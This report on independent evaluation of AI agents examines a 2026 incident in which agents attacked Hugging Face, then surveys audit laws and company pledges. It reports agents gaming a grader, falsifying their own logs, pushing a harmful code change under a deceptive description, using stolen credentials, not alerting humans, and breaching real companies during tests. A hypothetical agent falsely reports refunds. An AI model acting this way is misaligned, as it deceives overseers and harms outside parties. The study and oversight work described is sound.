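The agents did not need Hugging Face to get their answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood investigator's summary, reports that they took four hours to develop a cheat for the whole test. They held back from using it because they mistakenly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the code. They spent the following days trying to make a false success look genuine.

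This differs from the first public account. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's explanation as agents breaking in to steal the solutions. The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in how the grader worked, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The grader was plausibly the more common main motive, but the percentages are rough. An AI model classified the agents, the investigators had no time to check its work carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate in many cases.

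The remedy depends on the agents' motive. A developer could stop agents from stealing solutions by guarding the solutions better. But agents that already have the code and want to disguise how they got it would still have a reason to attack, so the developer would also have to remove the impossible tasks or give agents a way to report them.

### What the agents kept to themselves

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

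Hundreds of agents knew what other agents were doing, but when METR searched all the records, it found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans. None of those agents tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A developer relying on agents to report each other would have received no warning in this case.

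The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 runs, or about 7%, the log contained a command or result that did not match what had happened. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed at least one falsification that the investigators already knew about. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, and they saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier entries. These cases are still evidence that a capable agent can corrupt the log of tool calls.

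A search using a strict definition found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their records. Earlier searches using looser definitions put the figure at around 50%. Agents that gave a reason said they wanted to fool the automated grader. The investigators found few signs that agents were trying to deceive people. The clearest signs involved Hugging Face, such as a harmful change to its code submitted under an innocent description.

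### What the investigators could see

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how far the intrusion went, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good OpenAI's own investigation was and whether its planned repairs would help. The investigation nominally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later.

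| Evidence | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | Exchanges through other channels, probably a small minority |
| Records of runs | About 1,300, with the agents' full written reasoning | Small parts of most runs |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents involved | The internal model behind the other 95% or so, which OpenAI had shut down |
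| OpenAI's systems | Data that staff extracted on request | Direct access |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Any part in OpenAI's own inquiry |

The original plan was a single two-day visit. On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those records were useful for studying attackers but poor for estimating how many agents attacked, because the search left out most agents that did not. By the third visit, the investigators had 1,196 records from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message channel. The two sets overlapped. Until the last visit, the investigators also thought that a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it belonged to an agent.

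The investigators tested whether the larger collection of runs was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the run that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel. Other evaluators could use this method to measure completeness instead of relying on a developer's assurance. The test was limited here because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the runs. Agents could also have altered the messages, since they had gained enough control of the system to do so by 19 July and the investigators' copy dates from 20 July. The investigators think this is unlikely.

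All of this depended on OpenAI's willingness to extend the work. The company invited the investigators back twice, gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, and raised the limits on how fast they could process it. METR praises this openness and calls the exercise a precedent. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have been based on fewer than a quarter of the records, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, would have chosen which ones.

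OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

Their report discloses that the evaluators knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But the plants in Gujarat could influence their auditors both by choosing them and by paying them. METR's policy of refusing payment removes only the second influence, so an evaluator that wants access next time still has a reason to be lenient.

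### AI agents reading the records

The three investigators could not read 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, in six days. They gave the bulk of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators spot-checked what they could.

Some of the errors resemble the failures the investigators were studying. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. This is similar to the case of the agent that added up half a sales table, except that here the user was an expert looking for mistakes. Another AI analyst reported made-up differences between two sets of records.

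The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. One summarised the harmful change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change's description was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no evidence that an analyst lied but is not confident that it would have noticed.

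These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message count comes from a search for fixed text patterns, and a person can confirm a falsified command by looking at it. The findings about motives rest on an AI model's reading of long and obscure passages. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker still, because a charitable reader may have missed cases of deception. The investigators could have measured how often this happened by planting a few known cases among the records and counting how many the analysts found.

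They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they could not have done an investigation on this scale in the time they had without AI. OpenAI faces the same choice in its search through 50 petabytes of data.

### Two tests by a government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 122 runs from July 2026 in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs (about 8%). If the runs were independent, the true rate of affected runs could reasonably be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The number of affected runs is more useful for comparison than the number of actions, because an agent that has overstepped once may continue.

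The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests were switched off.

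A deployer should therefore not expect an attack in three out of ten uses of Astra. Customers get the model with filters and a different harness, and the harness made a large difference in OpenAI's own measurements after the break-in. A model that suspects a simulation may also behave worse than it would elsewhere. Comparing the two models is more informative than either percentage. The newer model overstepped more than four times as often, and a developer that checked only whether each model completed its task would not see the difference.

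### Research that looked finished

Outside experts can also judge work that has no state check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

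A software check that the code ran and the experiments produced numbers would have passed both projects as finished. Recognizing that the results were not good enough took people who had worked on the same questions. A company that uses agents for research will often have nobody like that, since it gives agents the questions its staff have not answered.

Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have judged a different approach more harshly than someone who hadn't. A stronger test would mix the agents' papers with papers written by people and not tell the reviewers which were which.

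### Tests that reached real companies

Tests can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2026, tests of models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the systems of real companies. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The earliest dated from April, so a breach could have gone unnoticed for up to three or four months before it was made public.

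When an agent is told to break into an imitation company and breaks into a real one instead, the mistake is hard to see from the test's results. The agent may still retrieve something that looks like the answer and sincerely report success, and a check on the answer might pass. To catch the mistake, the tester has to check which machines the agent contacted, ideally while the test is running.

Responsibility for the breach depends on who built the test environment and who was supposed to monitor it. If an outside firm was responsible for both, the breach is a failure of outside evaluation, however independent the firm was. If the developer supplied a faulty environment, an outside evaluator that trusted it made the same error as an agent that trusts a faulty tool. In either case, a second organisation helps only if it checks the connection itself.

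According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

### Eleven hours or 270

An outside evaluator can also run a test correctly and still be unable to give a clear result. METR regularly estimates the *time horizon* of AI models. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts runs in which the model cheated.

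To see how the range can become so wide, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves 30 properly, gets a passing score by cheating on another 40 and fails the rest.

| How cheating counts | Success rate | Is the time horizon above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 30 of 100 (30%) | No |
| Left out | 30 of 60 (50%) | Exactly 40 hours |
| As success | 70 of 100 (70%) | Yes |

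A deployer who needs the work done gets nothing from a run that cheated, which is a reason to count it as a failure rather than a success. But the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting the run as a failure can understate what the model can do. Leaving these runs out avoids both problems only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could have solved and tasks it could not.

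METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper figure means little more than that the model exceeded what the test can measure. METR was right to publish the whole range, because a developer could truthfully advertise only the higher number, and readers would not learn how much of it depended on cheating. But a buyer still can't tell from the range which tasks are safe to hand over. METR would need longer tasks and tests that are harder to cheat on to narrow the range, which more independence would not do.

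### Who noticed first

The cases differ in whether outsiders discovered a problem or examined one that somebody had already found.

| Case | What was already known | What outsiders added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | Anthropic did not know of these weaknesses | They discovered them |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI had traced it to its agents | An account of the agents' motives, cooperation and falsified records |
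| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI knew from July that its agents could attack outside targets | A rate for the new model and a comparison with an older one |
| Two research projects | The agents had completed the engineering | The judgement that the results were not acceptable |

Only the review at Anthropic clearly shows outside evaluators finding a fault that a developer had missed in its own systems. The research study comes close, but it tested what agents can do, not whether Anthropic had overlooked something.

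At OpenAI, the outside investigators mostly explained what had happened rather than discovering it. According to Fortune, OpenAI itself first described the agents' message board, at a security conference on 5 August, a week into the investigation. Who deserves credit for the account of the agents' motives is less clear. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, but the investigators did not see that report before it was published and had no mandate to confirm it. Agreement between the two should not count as independent confirmation, because both rely on the same records and OpenAI's analysis drew on the outside assessment.

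METR and Redwood's report was useful even though it came after the fact. Without it, readers would have had only OpenAI's word for why its agents attacked another company, and they would know less about how far such an agent's records can be trusted. The report was not the only outside check, since OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but it added a long public account whose main limitations readers can examine.

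The record probably misrepresents how often outside evaluators find something, but it is hard to tell whether it overstates or understates the rate. Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer volunteers or pays for them. The companies with the most to hide may never be evaluated. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information, so a serious finding might remain private.

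At OpenAI, the scope of the agreement did not let the investigators assess why warnings before the break-in were missed or whether the company's planned changes would prevent a recurrence. Axios noted that the public learned of those warnings from the company's own report.

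## What laws and company pledges require

METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI by invitation, so they could investigate only what the company had agreed to. Illinois has passed a law that will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028, which is more than most other measures require.

| Measure | Who is assessed | Which risks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models, if they have revenue above $500 million a year | Catastrophic | Yearly audits from 2028 |
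| California SB 813 | Anyone who volunteers | Any risk from an AI system or model | State criteria for evaluators due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody new, since it regulates the auditors | Whatever other state laws cover | 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Companies that volunteer | Harms the state chooses | Four-year pilot, passed in May 2026 |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Developers of the most capable models that have signed the code | Systemic, meaning large-scale | Since August 2025 |
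| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Very large developers | Catastrophic | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | The two companies | Mainly whether they follow their own safety practices | Announced in September 2026 |

Suppose an airline's customer-service agent runs on a leading developer's model. Over several months, the agent tells 2,000 customers that it has refunded them $686 each, but it issues none of the refunds. The airline owes these customers about $1.4 million and does not know it, because the agent marked every case as solved. A law or pledge would help here only if it led someone outside the airline and the developer to compare the agent's claims with the refund records.

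### Yearly audits in Illinois

California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers. Illinois is the first state to also require an independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those above a revenue threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor checks whether they have met these and related duties, but could do this without testing a model.

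The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the next year, as the plants in Gujarat could.

The law is stronger on access and publication. Auditors can see all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, although the developer may make them read the materials on its premises and restrict their notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The report must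 also explain the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.

None of this would lead an auditor to the missing refunds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. At $686 each, about 1.46 million refunds would have to go missing to reach that sum.

The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a model that evades control, or unsupervised conduct that is a cyberattack or would be a serious crime if a person did it. An agent that keeps a customer's money while claiming to have returned it may not meet this condition, even though its conduct resembles theft by false pretense, one of the listed crimes. That crime requires deliberate deception, and the agent may have misread a tool's reply.

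Illinois also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this greatly increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI took weeks to tell the agency about its access to the Australian Medicare portal. That access would probably not have met the definition, so the 72-hour deadline would not have made OpenAI report it sooner.

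### California regulates the evaluators

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the California law on independent verification organisations, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical expertise and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An organisation may accept payment from those companies at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. Each year, it must report its methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature, but it need not report its findings.

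The law explicitly makes hiring such an organisation voluntary. The airline could ask one to check its refunds, since the criteria cover AI systems in operation as well as models. But the airline would first have to suspect a problem or want reassurance that there was none.

Companies have one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the bill, under which courts in some lawsuits would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The final version gives companies less reason to seek an audit, but an audit that missed the problem also protects them less.

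CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers a companion law that creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the controls that state law requires for an AI system. They may not audit their own work, or accept a job if a business relationship would likely impair their independence. An auditor's employee may not take part in an audit if they had an important role in the matter under review at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

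An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting a job there only while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company and does not have to publish it. The report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor could not assess, including gaps in access. An airline that hired an auditor could then see whether anyone had looked at the refund database. AB 1405 sets standards for audits that other state laws require, but does not require any itself. More such laws may follow. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

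### Connecticut's voluntary seal

Connecticut's pilot is the measure most likely to cover the refunds. Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, describes how it will work. The state sets safety goals, and its Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five organisations, which develop technical criteria and check AI products against the goals. Companies that pass receive a seal of approval and can use the verification as evidence in civil lawsuits. An institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The pilot will run for four years, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*.

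Because the pilot covers products, the state could set a goal that agents tell customers the truth about completed transactions. If it did, and a company volunteered its product, an approved organisation could compare a sample of refund messages with the airline's database. A company that believes its agent works well has some reason to want a seal, but one that suspects refunds are missing has a reason not to volunteer.

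The legal benefit could also cause problems if the state's goals do not cover such claims. The airline could then show a court that its agent had passed verification, even though nobody had checked whether the agent's messages to customers were true. The court would need to know exactly what the organisation had tested.

### The European code and its exceptions

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The main duty in Appendix 3.5 is to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the developers' models (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues). Developers appoint these evaluators themselves. The code requires developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

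The European Commission's code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already gone through the code's risk assessment. The second is when the developer looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and cannot appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

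The second exception could matter a great deal while there are few qualified evaluators. It is reasonable to allow a release when nobody is available to test the model, but the developer controls some of the reasons evaluators might decline, such as the time and access it offers. The code would not help with the refunds in any case, because a fault at one airline is far smaller in scale than the systemic risks the code names: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

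### Proposals in Congress

Kalkar and colleagues describe two federal proposals that would make outside assessment more frequent. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. Organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce would carry out the assessments and verify that the developer is reducing catastrophic risks. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also provides for audits twice a year. It would protect the evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws.

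Licensing would give the government some control over who is qualified to evaluate models, a decision Illinois leaves largely to the developer. Legal protection could make evaluators more willing to publish unfavourable findings, but it would also protect careless evaluators that approved an unsafe model. Neither proposal would lead to an evaluation at the airline, because both concern catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

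Kalkar and colleagues also cite a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

### What the pledges of September 2026 have produced

Developers' earlier promises of outside evaluation were cautious. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which promises it "when available and feasible". In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. He presented them as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators access similar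 to an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Kalkar and colleagues report that by November, Anthropic had partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. They add that tensions over publishing findings already threatened the independence of the embedded evaluations, and that limits on time and access raised doubts about their quality.

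A dispute over publication was predictable, because a public promise does not give evaluators a legal right to publish. Illinois law will partly settle this for its yearly audits from 2028 by requiring publication within 30 days, although the developer will still make the redactions. The arrangement with Accenture also raises the question of independence. To carry out audits that California law requires, the new practice would have to show that its relationship with Anthropic did not impair its judgement of the company.

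The White House accord of 29 September also provides for an external auditor. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that leading technology companies signed it. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor could not use it to insist on examining something a company preferred to keep private.

An evaluator embedded at the developer might learn from the developer's test records how often its models falsely claim success. If the evaluator published that rate, it would be a useful warning for the airline. But the refund records belong to the airline, so the evaluator could not open them even with all the access the developer's staff have.

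### Everyday failures or catastrophes first

Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers and developers are building verification around catastrophic risks at a few frontier companies and neglecting the systems that people use every day. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. They think current plans confuse whom to evaluate with whose decisions the results should inform. An airline deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds learns little from an audit of the developer's precautions against biological weapons.

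They would have evaluators verify a particular use of AI, using evidence from both the developer and the deployer. In the refund example, the airline would supply its database, logs and customer complaints, and the developer would supply version records and test results. The airline would then receive the findings about its own system, but not the developer's trade secrets.

Deployers often cannot obtain the developer's part of this evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency provided it late and incompletely, which hindered later audits. Kalkar and colleagues want laws that require developers to share such information with the evaluators of deployed systems, and a neutral authority to decide disputes over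 access. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass by withholding evidence.

Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that could gain from a wider market for AI evaluation. Their argument still has to be weighed against a good case for starting with the gravest risks. Nobody can reverse 50 deaths, whereas the airline can pay 2,000 refunds late, with compensation. Customers will also eventually notice that their money has not arrived, but a weakness in the controls on a developer's internal agents may stay hidden from outsiders until the agents do serious harm. Charnock, Williams and colleagues give this as a reason to begin with internal use, since outsiders can hardly examine it without an employee's access.

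Some of the evidence that Kalkar and colleagues cite supports this order. Respondents to a survey about verification organisations found them useful mainly where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was inadequate. Kalkar and colleagues also acknowledge that qualified evaluators are few and that many move in the same circles as the developers' staff.

However, limiting the definition of catastrophe to a single incident leaves out harm that accumulates. Suppose the fault behind the missing refunds came from a widely used model and affected 1,000 businesses as badly as the airline. The total loss would be about $1.4 billion, above the Illinois threshold, but each business would see only its own $1.4 million, if it noticed anything. The law would not treat the losses as catastrophic because they would not come from one incident or from any of the listed kinds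 of conduct.

An ordinary programmer could compare the 2,000 refund messages with the airline's payments database, so a law requiring such checks would take few specialists away from the frontier companies. This also weakens the objection that there are too few evaluators.
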